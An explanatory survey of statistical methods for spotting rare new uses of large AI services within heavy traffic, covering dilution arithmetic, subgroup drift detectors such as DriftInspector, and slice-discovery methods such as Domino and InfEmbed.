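# Detecting small new uses of AI systems in very large and varied traffic

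## Why overall statistics miss a small new use

Companies that run large AI services assess a model's safety before releasing it, but people then put the model to uses that the assessment did not cover, a few of which may be dangerous. To find one early, a company has to notice a use that was absent or negligible at the time of the assessment and is now growing within ordinary traffic, when it may still account for only one request in a million. Nobody can write a filter for such a use beforehand, because nobody has described it yet. Keeping statistics on all traffic and waiting for them to change mostly doesn't work for a use this small, largely for arithmetic reasons.

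More testing before release would help only partly. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clio* that benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) cover only the problems somebody thought to look for. The paper describes a system, also called Clio, that Anthropic built to group conversations with its assistant, Claude, by subject so that staff can review what people do with it. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop. Its staff had mapped the risks and red-teamed the model, but they assumed they had still missed some, so they ran Clio on a large sample of real sessions after the launch. People also find more uses for a product as they get used to it. In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that users in a sample of recent accounts sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing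 up than at the start, and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried.

The volume is very large. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. In July 2025, when ChatGPT had somewhat over half a billion users, OpenAI (2025) put its traffic at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so today's number is presumably a good deal higher. These messages don't include software developers' traffic, which OpenAI put at more than 15 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) a minute earlier in 2026, or over 20 trillion a day.

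### Traffic, groups and windows

If a service receives one billion requests a day and 1,000 of them belong to a new use, that use produces about one request every minute and a half, while the service receives more than 11,000 requests a second.

Traffic here means all the requests a service receives in a period. A subpopulation, or group, is a set of requests that share a use, a topic or a kind of user. Its prevalence is its share of all traffic. The new use in the example has a prevalence of one in a million.

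Real services have groups of every size. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that three broad topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) made up nearly 80% of conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. Yet that rate is a hundred times the prevalence in the example, and OpenAI's staff knew what they were looking for.

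Without a description of the target, analysts usually compare traffic from two periods. The reference window is past traffic they treat as normal, and the current window is the recent traffic they are examining. Drift is a change between the two windows, either in the distribution of inputs or in how inputs relate to correct outputs. A new use normally changes the distribution of inputs, because people send things they did not send before. It can also change the correct answer to a familiar question, if that answer depends on what the person plans to do with it.

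To compare texts, a computer first represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. An algorithm can then search for clusters, or groups of nearby embeddings, without anyone labelling the texts first.

### The changed traffic as a mixture

Call the distribution of the old traffic P, the distribution of the new use Q, and the new use's prevalence ρ. The current traffic is then the mixture

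(1 − ρ)P + ρQ.

A random request comes from the new use, with distribution Q, with probability ρ, and otherwise from the same distribution as before, P. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applies this formula to a service in which some customers secretly try to copy the model through its answers. There, P is the honest traffic and Q is the copiers' queries. The paper names "mixed-traffic dilution" as one of the main obstacles to finding the copiers.

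This statement of the detector's task also gives the two basic measures of its quality. The false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when the traffic comes from P alone. Power is the probability of an alarm when the change is present and the traffic comes from the mixture. The designer sets a maximum false alarm rate and then tries to get as much power as possible within that limit. A false alarm rate means little without its unit, since in heavy traffic a rate of 5% per request produces far more false alarms than 5% per day. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and for a rare target it can be very low even when the false alarm rate is low too.

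### What happens to the mean

Take any numerical measure of a request, such as its length or its closeness to some topic. Write μ_P for its mean in the old traffic and μ_Q for its mean in the new use. The mean of the mixture is

(1 − ρ)μ_P + ρμ_Q = μ_P + ρ(μ_Q − μ_P).

A new use moves the overall mean by the difference between its own mean and that of the other traffic, multiplied by its prevalence, ρ. Suppose the difference is 10 standard deviations. This is enormous, equivalent to a group of men averaging about 70 centimetres taller than other men. If ρ is one in a million, the overall mean moves by 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001 standard deviations.

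The mean of a day's traffic also varies by chance. Its sampling error is one standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of requests. For a billion requests, the square root is about 31,600, so the sampling error is about 0.00003 standard deviations. The shift we need to detect is about a third of that.

A shift one third the size of the noise is almost no help in detecting the new use. If the analyst knows the old mean exactly and sets the threshold for a false alarm rate of 5% per day, the alarm goes off on about 9% of days with the new use (the detector's power), compared with 5% of days without it. The new use would have to grow to roughly 9,300 requests for the detector to reach 90% power within one day at the same false alarm rate. That figure is this detector's minimum detectable prevalence, the smallest prevalence it finds with a stated power, false alarm rate and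 delay.

Waiting longer reduces the sampling error, but it also gives ordinary use more time to change. Averaging over about 86 days would give 90% power for the original 1,000 requests a day only if P stayed fixed throughout, and it won't. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of ChatGPT messages devoted to making, analysing or finding media rose to 7.8% after the company released a new image model in April 2026. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% of use to more than 70%. In the running example, a change of a hundredth of a percentage point in the share of one ordinary topic is 100,000 requests a day, a hundred times the new use. Over weeks, ordinary changes in what people ask for will usually be far larger than the sampling error.

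### Comparing whole distributions

Dilution also weakens tests that compare the two windows in full, rather than only their means. The share of requests with any given property can change by at most ρ. Liu and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between two batches of embeddings. The underlying MMD between the old traffic and the mixture is exactly ρ times the MMD between the old traffic and the new use.

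Tests of this kind miss changes much larger than one in a million. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) re-ran a benchmark called Failing Loudly, in which researchers alter collections of images in known ways and check whether statistical tests detect the change. Each test used 1,000 images. The easiest alterations to detect changed both the images and the mix of labels. All three tests caught every one of these on handwritten digits, but only about 60% on small colour photographs. When the alteration removed classes of images, the best test, which used MMD, caught 60% on the digits and 27% on the photographs. Each collection has only ten classes, so removing classes is a big change by the standards of AI traffic. But the samples were also tiny by those standards, so the percentages don't carry over to a service with a billion requests a day.

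*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) comes closer to the case of a single changed group. Its simulated data had ten variables, and the shift affected only cases where the first variable was outside the range −3.5 to 3.5. Over 25 random draws of the data, MMD and a second general-purpose method had considerably less power than a test designed to find a shifted subgroup. The paper attributes this to the difficulty such methods have with many variables, so dilution is probably not the whole explanation. The same difficulty may arise with AI traffic, since text embeddings commonly have hundreds of dimensions.

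### Where the signal goes

Averaging hides the 1,000 requests, but they are still in the data. If the measure followed a bell curve in the old traffic, about one request in a billion would lie more than six standard deviations above the mean. The new use, centred ten standard deviations above the mean, would add nearly 1,000 more, so an analyst who counted extreme values would find it on the first day. But the analyst would have to pick the right measure without knowing what the new use is. Real traffic also has much longer tails than a bell curve, and a billion requests contain many harmless oddities.

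Reading a random sample can also miss the new use. Tamkin and colleagues describe an analysis of one million Claude conversations. A random sample of one million requests from the running example would contain, on average, one request from the new use, and there is about a 37% chance that it would contain none. Even if one appeared, a reader would have no reason to suspect from a single odd request that there were others like it.

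Shrinking the pool of traffic around the new use is more promising. In the table, the 1,000 requests and their difference of 10 standard deviations stay fixed, and only the amount of surrounding traffic changes.

| Requests in the pool | Prevalence of the new use | Movement of the mean (standard deviations) | Sampling error (standard deviations) | Movement divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
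| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 0.3 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 3 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |

In a pool of one million, the same 1,000 requests move the mean by ten times its sampling error, which almost any test would catch. This is the basic reason to divide traffic into topics, clusters or accounts before testing it. Dividing helps only if it gathers the new use into one place. Splitting the traffic at random into a thousand pools makes detection harder, because each pool has the same prevalence of one in a million but less data. A thousand pools also mean a thousand comparisons a day, each with a chance of a false alarm.

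### Three forms of emergence

Whether a way of dividing the traffic groups the new requests together depends on how Q relates to P. Detectors behave quite differently in three cases.

Some uses are unlike anything before, so Q lies in a region where P has almost nothing. This was presumably true of many requests in the first days after Claude could operate a desktop. Each request is unusual by itself, so a method that measures the distance to the nearest examples in the reference window has some evidence of the new use from the first request. The requests will also tend to form a separate cluster. However, most novel requests are innocent, and distance from past traffic does not indicate whether a request is dangerous.

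Other uses were already present in the reference window and have since grown. Suppose a use accounted for 100 requests a day then and accounts for 1,000 now. Today's requests all have close neighbours in the old data, so a search for unfamiliar requests will find nothing, but comparing counts for the same group of requests in the two windows will show a tenfold increase. If the reference window is always the previous week, however, a use that grows by 2% a day will only ever be about 15% larger than in the reference window. That is easy to dismiss for a small topic, yet in four months the use will be ten times its original size. An entirely new use also becomes a case of this kind once it has been around long enough to enter the reference window.

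The hardest case is a familiar-looking request made for a new purpose. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large set of conversations in which many different accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and staff established that the activity was coordinated abuse only by investigating the accounts. The copiers that Liu and colleagues study also send questions that anyone might ask, such as ones about medical knowledge. OpenAI described a related difficulty in May 2026, saying that signs of risk in conversations about self-harm and harm to others can be subtle, spread over several messages or buried in otherwise ordinary talk.

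In this last case, μ_Q − μ_P is close to zero for any measure of a single request's text. The mean shifts by ρ times this difference, so the use can grow a great deal with little effect on the mean. Splitting the traffic into finer topics doesn't help much either. A detector needs a different unit of observation, such as the account, the whole conversation or a batch of queries from one source. For example, comparing accounts can distinguish one operator who uses a thousand accounts to ask for keywords on one topic from a thousand people who each ask for a few keywords.

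## A benchmark for drift confined to a subgroup, and the DriftInspector method

A milder form of the same dilution affects drift detection in ordinary predictive models. Engineers usually monitor a model's overall accuracy, which barely changes when the model starts failing on one small group of cases. *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) tests how small the group can be before standard detectors miss the change.

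### The Subgroup Agrawal benchmark

The data are artificial loan applications. A generator from 1993 gives each applicant nine attributes, such as salary, age, education level and postcode, and applies one of ten fixed rules to decide whether to approve the loan. Researchers usually simulate drift by replacing one rule with another for every applicant. The Subgroup Agrawal benchmark changes the rule only for a randomly chosen subgroup. The mix of applicants stays the same, so the change can't be detected from the inputs alone.

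To make a subgroup of a given size, the program picks random ranges of random attributes. These attributes are independent and evenly distributed, so a subgroup's expected share of the data is the product of the shares of its ranges. The program keeps a new range only if it brings this product closer to the target. For a target of 5%, for example, it chose a subgroup of applicants aged 29 to 77 with one of the three lowest education levels and one particular postcode, who made up 5.5% of a sample of 10,000. In a check of 1,000 subgroups, 83% came within one percentage point of the target, but that margin is loose when the target is 1%.

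Giobergia and colleagues tried subgroup sizes from 1% to 100% of the data and ran 100 experiments for each size, half with drift and half without. In each experiment, a small decision tree learned the original rule from 10,000 applicants and then classified 200 batches of 1,000. In the experiments with drift, the new rule gradually replaced the original around the hundredth batch.

All four detectors work from the model's errors. DDM (Drift Detection Method) raises an alarm when the error rate rises well above its earlier minimum. EDDM tracks the distance between successive errors, which should help with slow changes. HDDM uses Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an average is likely to deviate from its expected value by chance, and FHDDM applies the same bound to short windows for faster detection.

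All four detectors were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up about 10% of the data or more, but below that none was satisfactory because they missed too many drifts. The rate of missed drifts rose sharply as the subgroup shrank, and the rise began at the largest subgroup size for EDDM and the smallest for DDM. The false alarm rate hardly varied with subgroup size, as expected, because the experiments without drift contain no changed subgroup. In one example, accuracy on a subgroup with 2% of the data fell to zero while overall accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points.

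I would not read the 10% figure as a statistical limit.

A 2-point drop is large for this amount of data. The first and last 50 batches contain 50,000 applicants each, so if overall accuracy starts at 80%, a 2-point difference between them is about eight times its sampling error. The detectors probably miss it because they test for quicker rises in the error rate. In the running example, however, the drop is too small to distinguish from sampling error. Even if the model fails on all 1,000 requests of the new use, overall accuracy falls by less than one part in a million, while the sampling error for a billion requests is about 13 parts in a million.

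The benchmark's false alarm rates also depend on a calibration step that a live service could not easily copy. Giobergia and colleagues count the detections in each experiment and use 30% of the experiments to choose how many detections should count as drift. Without such a step, the same detectors can raise many more false alarms. The tests in *What Changed?* (2026) found no setting at which DDM or EDDM avoided false alarms on unchanging data.

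The choice of model matters too. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran DDM on one gradually drifting stream with different classifiers. DDM averaged about 238,000 observations between false alarms with a naive Bayes classifier and about 1,400 with a Hoeffding tree. Subgroup Agrawal uses only one kind of model, so its 10% is a rough figure.

### Monitoring every common combination

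The usual remedy is to choose some segments in advance and monitor each one separately. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports on seven sessions with practitioners, and in four of them participants did this for segments such as countries, age bands or product categories. In a related medical example, *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) simulated an influx of patients from groups on which a cancer detector performed poorly, including those aged 80 and over. A running-total test on the detector's sensitivity detected the resulting decline quickly, with few false alarms.

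Someone still has to choose the right segments. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists finding the affected subgroups as an open problem. DriftInspector, the method in Giobergia and de Alfaro's *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024), avoids this choice by monitoring every combination of attributes that is common enough.

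DriftInspector starts from the training data, whose records need readable attributes such as age band or type of employer. An algorithm lists every combination of attribute values that covers at least a set share of the records (1% in the experiments). The list also includes the group of all records. Subgroups can overlap, so "women", "women under 36" and "women under 36 in the private sector" may all be on the list. If a combination covers too few records, so does every narrower version of it, and the algorithm can skip those.

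DriftInspector then works out which subgroups each new record belongs to. Checking some 200,000 definitions one by one would be slow, so it multiplies two matrices that are mostly zeros. The first has a row for each record, with a 1 for each attribute value the record has. The second has a row for each subgroup and splits a total weight of 1 equally among the values in the subgroup's definition. Multiplying the first matrix by the transpose of the second gives the fraction of each definition that each record meets. For example, a man under 36 in the private sector scores 2/3 for "women under 36 in the private sector". Rounding down turns partial matches into 0 and leaves full matches at 1, which gives the membership matrix.

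From this matrix and the correct labels, the method counts the correct predictions, a, and the incorrect ones, b, for every subgroup at once. It does so for a reference window and a current window. It treats the predictions like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and represents the subgroup's true accuracy by a Beta distribution with parameters a + 1 and b + 1. The mean and variance of this distribution are

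μ = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

ν = (a + 1)(b + 1) / [(a + b + 2)²(a + b + 3)].

The variance is large when the subgroup has few records. The Welch t statistic divides the change in mean between the reference window, R, and the current window, C, by the combined uncertainty:

t = |μ_R − μ_C| / √(ν_R + ν_C).

DriftInspector raises an alarm if t exceeds a threshold for even one subgroup. It also ranks the subgroups by t, so staff can see where the change is. Giobergia and de Alfaro set the threshold at 5. This is high, but with so many subgroups, a lower threshold would often produce alarms by chance.

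In Adult, one of their datasets, a subgroup with 1% of the data has about 41 records in each window. If the model got 37 of them right in the reference window, t passes the threshold of 5 only if the model gets 17 or fewer right in the current one. Accuracy in the subgroup therefore has to fall from 90% to about 41%.

### Results on Adult and CelebA

Adult contains 48,842 records of people's demographic details, from which a model predicts their income bracket. It yields 192,099 subgroups when each must include at least 1% of the records. CelebA contains 205,599 photographs of faces with annotations such as "wavy hair", and yields 26,597 subgroups. For CelebA, the model predicts whether a face is labeled "attractive".

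Giobergia and de Alfaro trained each model on half the data and divided the rest into 30 batches. The first ten batches had no drift, the next ten had increasing drift in one randomly chosen subgroup, and the last ten kept the drift at its full level. To create the drift, they reversed the correct labels of people in the subgroup on Adult and blurred the photographs on CelebA. The reference window covered five of the first ten batches, and the current window covered five of the last ten. They ran up to 50 experiments with drift for each subgroup size, and an equal number without.

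They compared DriftInspector with seven detectors that monitor only overall performance. The table gives the results for six of them, averaged over all subgroup sizes. Since half the experiments had drift, each false alarm rate can be calculated from the detector's accuracy and its rate of missed drifts. The rates are per experiment.

| Detector | Missed drifts, Adult | False alarms, Adult | Missed drifts, CelebA | False alarms, CelebA |
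|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 15% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| DDM | 25% | 2% | 12% | 7% |
| Page-Hinkley | 26% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| Fisher's exact test | 35% | 10% | 17% | 18% |
| Chi-squared test | 38% | 8% | 20% | 18% |
| ADWIN | 45% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| HDDM | 46% | 2% | 21% | 8% |

The seventh, KSWIN, missed fewer drifts than DriftInspector on CelebA but raised far more false alarms. DriftInspector's advantage came from small subgroups, because all the methods were nearly perfect once the subgroup reached about 10% of the data. For the same reason, its average of 15% missed drifts on Adult understates how often it missed drift in the smallest subgroups.

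The low false alarm rates may not carry over to other data. Giobergia and de Alfaro found that a threshold of about 5 worked best for small subgroups on Adult, the same dataset they report results on. In a test on artificial data from digit displays, where any drift affected all the data, DriftInspector raised false alarms in 45% of the experiments without drift.

The person who receives an alarm also has to work out which subgroup drifted. In one CelebA experiment, the blurred subgroup was young people with big lips, lipstick and wavy hair, who made up 7.5% of the test images. DriftInspector ranked this subgroup 17th, and many of the subgroups above it were narrower versions of it. After the researchers removed near-duplicates from the list, it ranked second.

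### Applying DriftInspector to AI traffic

DriftInspector needs feedback fairly soon on whether each prediction was correct. Users' reactions provide this in spam filtering and online advertising, but a chatbot's answer to an open question often has no single correct label. A second language model can judge the answers instead. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a drop in quality confined to one topic, with a cheap judge scoring every answer and a better, more expensive judge scoring a sample. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected a mild drop, even when the expensive judge scored 30% of the answers, while separate monitors for each topic detected it on the same budget. The judge's scoring may change when its provider updates it, so Li has it regularly re-score a fixed set of answers that people have already scored.

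A more basic problem with dangerous uses is that the model may answer every request correctly, in which case accuracy would not drop. DriftInspector's arithmetic works for any yes-or-no outcome, so a provider could instead monitor, for example, how often a safety filter flags a request. But the provider would have to pick an outcome that the new use changes.

The readable attributes are easier to supply. A provider may know a user's language, country and type of account, and a classifier could add the topic of each request. But the list of subgroups comes from past data, so requests from a completely new use end up in existing subgroups that share their attributes, where ordinary requests dilute them again.

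Dividing the traffic this way still helps somewhat. In the running example, a subgroup with 1% of the traffic receives 10 million requests a day. Suppose that all requests of the new use fall into one such subgroup, that the model fails on all of them, and that its accuracy on other requests stays at 80%. In a comparison of one day with another, t would reach 5 once the new use had grown to about 11,000 requests a day, a tenth of the roughly 110,000 needed without subgroups. But the new use would still have to grow elevenfold, and the provider would need a label for every request in the subgroup.

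Lowering the minimum share would let DriftInspector check smaller subgroups, but it would take longer. In the researchers' timings, going from 5% to 1% made it ten times slower because there were so many more subgroups to check. A minimum share of one in a million would be 10,000 times lower than 1%.

DriftInspector also misses growth in an existing use if the model handles that use as well as before, because it compares a subgroup's accuracy in the two windows but not its size. The membership matrix contains the counts needed to compare sizes, but Giobergia and de Alfaro leave the detection of shifts without labels to future work.

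### Fewer labels and no predefined groups

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 drop one or more of these requirements. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues, 2026) replaces readable attributes with clusters and runs a separate ADWIN detector on the model's errors in each cluster. Retraining only where a detector raised an alarm cut the retraining effort by up to 75%, with competitive accuracy. But the experiments also introduced the shifts cluster by cluster, which suits a detector organised the same way. The method still needs labels to identify the errors.

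The test in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, called SHIFT, searches for the affected subgroup instead of working through a list. It uses part of the data to find cases that seem to have got worse, and the rest to test whether they really have. The test needs separate data because a search through enough subgroups will find one that looks bad by chance. In the simulations described earlier, with 8,000 cases from each of the two periods, SHIFT had a power of 94% when the inputs shifted and 56% when the correct outputs did, compared with 46% and 6% for MMD. SHIFT also detected drops in accuracy on online comments represented by embeddings of 768 numbers, so it doesn't depend on readable attributes. However, it needs labels, and in the simulations it considered only subgroups with at least 5% of the data.

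Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, use only 20 labels at each time step. Their method uses some of them near past large errors and the rest in places it has not checked recently. They set the alarm threshold to give one false alarm every 200 steps on average. When the correct outputs changed in 1% of the input space, their method detected the change 39% sooner on average than random sampling did. Weak changes were still slow to detect. When most labels went near past large errors, a change as large as the ordinary noise took 105 to 120 steps to detect, and one three times as large took 16 to 19. Concentrating labels this way also works only if an early sample lands in the affected area. In the running example, 20 randomly chosen requests per step would include one from the new use about once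 in 50,000 steps.

Other methods need no labels and look for changes in the inputs. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, compare embeddings of driving situations from two sets of road tests. They train a classifier to tell which set a situation came from. If it does better than guessing, they average its outputs over each situation's nearest neighbours to find the regions where the sets differ. On artificial data with a local difference, the classifier was right 53.1% of the time, which was enough to detect the difference.

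In the running example, this approach would fail at its first stage. Lu and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier's advantage over guessing is half the total variation distance between the two distributions, a measure of how much they differ. For a new use, that distance is at most the use's prevalence, so at one in a million the best possible classifier would be right at most 50.00005% of the time. The overall test would find no difference, and the method would stop before examining any region.

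Locating a change also takes more data than detecting it. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) simulated data in five categories, two of which accounted for the drift. With 500 samples from each period, the test detected the drift decisively but identified exactly the right two categories only 61% of the time. With 5,000 samples, this rose to 98%.

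Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, explain why drift is hard to locate in embeddings. Most methods divide the data into groups and test each one. Groups formed without looking at when each sample arrived fit the change poorly. Methods that use arrival times to form the groups need separate data for the tests, which leaves few samples in each group.

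They instead train a classifier to predict from a sample's content whether it came from before or after the change. They compare its score for each sample with its scores for other samples that it did not see in training. If the comparison makes one of the two periods very unlikely, they count the sample as part of the drift. They repeat this with many random selections of training data and take the median result. Because they don't need a separate test for each group, they can use more of the data for training.

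With a small neural network as the classifier, this method outperformed the older ones on two image collections, each with 10 drifting images out of 120 (8%). The change in a third collection was subtler, with photographs of a fish facing one way replaced by photographs of it facing the other. For that test the researchers used 500 images, 98 of them (20%) drifting, because no method did better than chance with fewer. Hinder and colleagues leave cases with only a few drifting samples to future work.

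## Slice discovery and the Domino method

DriftInspector checks groups defined by readable attributes, which photographs and free text usually lack. Slice discovery researchers look for groups in the embeddings instead. They start from a single labelled dataset, without a reference window or a list of groups, and search for the parts where a model does worst.

For example, some models trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. These models often make mistakes on patients who don't have a drain, and the hospital's data may not record which images show one.

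### A formal statement of the problem

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem formally. A method takes a trained classifier and a set of labelled examples, and returns several slicing functions, each marking the examples in one suspected slice. The true slices must be coherent, meaning that an expert would recognise what their members have in common. The classifier must also perform worse inside each slice than outside it by more than a chosen margin, which was 10 percentage points of accuracy in the experiments with trained models.

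Write S = 1 for an example that belongs to a true slice and ψ = 1 for one that a slicing function marks. The method succeeds if, for every true slice, at least one of its functions satisfies

P(S = 1 | ψ = 1) > β.

In other words, the function's precision must exceed a threshold β, whose value the definition does not set. A function that marks 10 members of a slice and misses the other 990 can still meet the definition. That matters little for finding a new use, because ten genuine requests would probably be enough for an analyst to recognise it. There is also a practical reason to leave recall (the share of the true slice that a method finds) out of the definition. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that the slices a method finds may split or merge the true ones, so recall depends on how the evaluator matches found slices to true ones.

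### Domino step by step

Domino first embeds every input in a space shared by images and text. For ordinary photographs it uses CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text and places a photograph close to phrases that describe it. For X-rays and recordings of brain activity, the researchers trained similar models on doctors' reports.

Next, Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from a fixed number of overlapping clusters. Each cluster has its own typical embedding z, its own mix of correct labels y and its own mix of model predictions ŷ. The likelihood of one example is a sum over the clusters j:

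Σ P(S = j) · P(z | S = j) · P(y | S = j)^γ · P(ŷ | S = j)^γ.

The fitting algorithm alternates between assigning examples to clusters and re-estimating the clusters, until the total likelihood stops improving. The exponent γ sets how much weight the labels and predictions get relative to the embedding. A high value favours clusters full of one kind of mistake, though the inputs in them may be less similar. Lowering γ favours clusters of similar inputs, but the model may do well on those inputs. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, fit 25 clusters, and keep those where the predictions differ most from the labels.

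Domino uses this model because a simpler approach often failed. That approach adds each example's error to its embedding as one more number and runs an ordinary clustering algorithm, but the other numbers probably outweigh the error when the algorithm forms clusters.

To describe a slice in words, Domino averages the embeddings of its members and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. This leaves what sets the slice apart from the rest of the class. Domino then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches this difference.

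### Tests with known slices

To measure success, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, each with a model trained to fail on a known slice. In some settings a subclass was rare, making up 1% to 10% of its class in the training data. In others the label was correlated with an irrelevant feature, as with the chest drains, or the slice had many wrong labels.

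The evaluation of Domino uses precision-at-10, the share of a method's ten most confident examples for a slice that belong to the true slice. In that evaluation, Domino identified 36% of the slices, while no earlier method identified more than 23%. For photographs, the exact name of the slice or a synonym came first in Domino's list of phrases in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice.

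On rare and mislabelled slices of photographs, the mixture model had an average precision-at-10 of 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method. But where the classifier being tested relied on an irrelevant correlation, simply grouping examples by their correct label and the classifier's prediction worked better. Rare slices were generally the hardest to find, and even the rarest made up 1% of a class, far more than one in a million.

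### InfEmbed and errors with the same cause

Two X-rays may look alike to an expert even though the model gets them wrong for unrelated reasons. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats a slice as coherent if its errors are "wrong for the same reason", rather than if they look alike. Its method, InfEmbed, looks for that reason in the training data.

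An influence function estimates how much the model's loss on a test example would change if someone removed one training example and retrained the model. Listing this number for every training example gives what Wang and colleagues call the test example's influence explanation. These lists are as long as the training set, so InfEmbed compresses each into an embedding of about 100 numbers and groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. If the calculation uses only the model's last layer, the similarity of two examples is

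[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′],

where y is the correct label, p the model's predicted probabilities and x the model's internal representation of the input. Two examples therefore end up together if they look similar to the model and it makes the same kind of mistake on both.

InfEmbed had higher precision than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and slice type on Domino's own benchmark. For rare slices of photographs, InfEmbed scored 0.65 and Domino scored 0.40. InfEmbed also found a slice that a person would be unlikely to think of, containing vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images that contributed most to the model's errors on this slice all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. However, InfEmbed needs the model's gradients and training data, whereas Domino needs only the model's predictions.

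### Later methods and language models

Domino remains a standard comparison, though newer methods usually beat it. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested it on the same benchmark in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. Its precision-at-10 ranged from 36% to 53% depending on the type of slice, compared with 47% to 61% for their own method. Their method looks for high-error examples that are close neighbours of one another, but the analyst has to fix the slice size in advance.

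Most of these tests used images. Errors by language models need a richer description, because a free-text answer can be wrong in many ways. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, note that embeddings of the prompt alone tend to group failures by topic and so mix different mistakes. They have a language model describe each mistake, then embed the description together with the question. Even so, 32% to 51% of the failures, depending on the model tested, did not fall into any cluster.

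Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, represents a task mainly by which of 18 language models fail it. Clustering 1,253 difficult tasks this way left 3% outside any cluster, compared with 45% when clustering by meaning alone. Part of the difference may arise because Saban classes two-thirds of the tasks as universal failures, which must have very similar failure patterns. Even so, if clustering by meaning alone can leave out that many tasks, a search for new uses that relies on it could easily miss a small group.

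A tree of clusters removes the need to choose one level of detail. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to name the skill that each test question requires, then embeds the names and splits them repeatedly with k-means. At each node, it tests whether accuracy is significantly below a threshold. It reports a node as a weakness only if its larger children are also significantly below the threshold, because otherwise a poor score on "algebra" might come entirely from abstract algebra. It skips nodes with too few questions and does not correct for the number of nodes tested.

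Without a correction, some findings may be due to chance, a problem SHIFT avoids by testing on separate data. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) examined the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on two public benchmarks. An automatic slice search found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on one benchmark and 85% to 93% on the other. The researchers then tested their own list of properties, such as question length, against randomly shuffled versions of the same properties. None passed, so none went on to the planned second check on separate data. In an earlier analysis of one benchmark, a property associated with a 36-point difference in error rates showed a difference of only 5 points in the separate data.

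However, their check has low statistical power. In simulations with 115 to 160 examples and groups containing half of them, it confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time, and it would do worse on rare groups.

### Replacing "misclassified" with "arrived this week"

Domino's mixture model can use signals other than errors. An analyst could replace the label and the prediction with a single variable recording whether a request arrived this week or last week. The clusters worth examining would then be those with an unusually high share of this week's requests.

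Suppose the analyst fits 25 clusters this way, then draws a fresh sample of 10,000 requests from each week and assigns them to clusters by their embeddings alone. The fresh sample keeps the test separate from the search, as in SHIFT. One cluster receives 40 requests, of which 34 arrived this week. If usage had not changed, the expected number from this week would be 20, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The probability of 34 or more is about 1 in 240,000 for one cluster, and the probability that any of the 25 would be this lopsided is about 1 in 10,000.

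The cluster has clearly grown, but it might only be about a new film. Staff could use a classifier's risk rating as a second signal and look first at clusters that are both new and risky. The rating would not help with uses such as the coordinated keyword requests described earlier, where each request looks harmless.

Once staff have confirmed some examples, they can label more to find the rest. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to choose which comments a person should label, usually those it classified with the least confidence. With 250 labels out of a possible 12,504, it recognised membership of one slice of online comments with 85.8% accuracy. Accuracy is the wrong measure for a use with a prevalence of one in a million, though, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9999% accurate.

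### What the error signal contributes

Errors are a better signal than recency because they are usually rare. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a model sorted 7,600 news articles by subject and made 475 mistakes. One slice contained 45 business articles that the model labelled as world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries. These articles were 0.6% of the data but 9% of the errors, so looking only at errors made the slice 16 times as concentrated. If an analyst compares two weeks with equal traffic, keeping only this week's requests makes a new use at most twice as concentrated.

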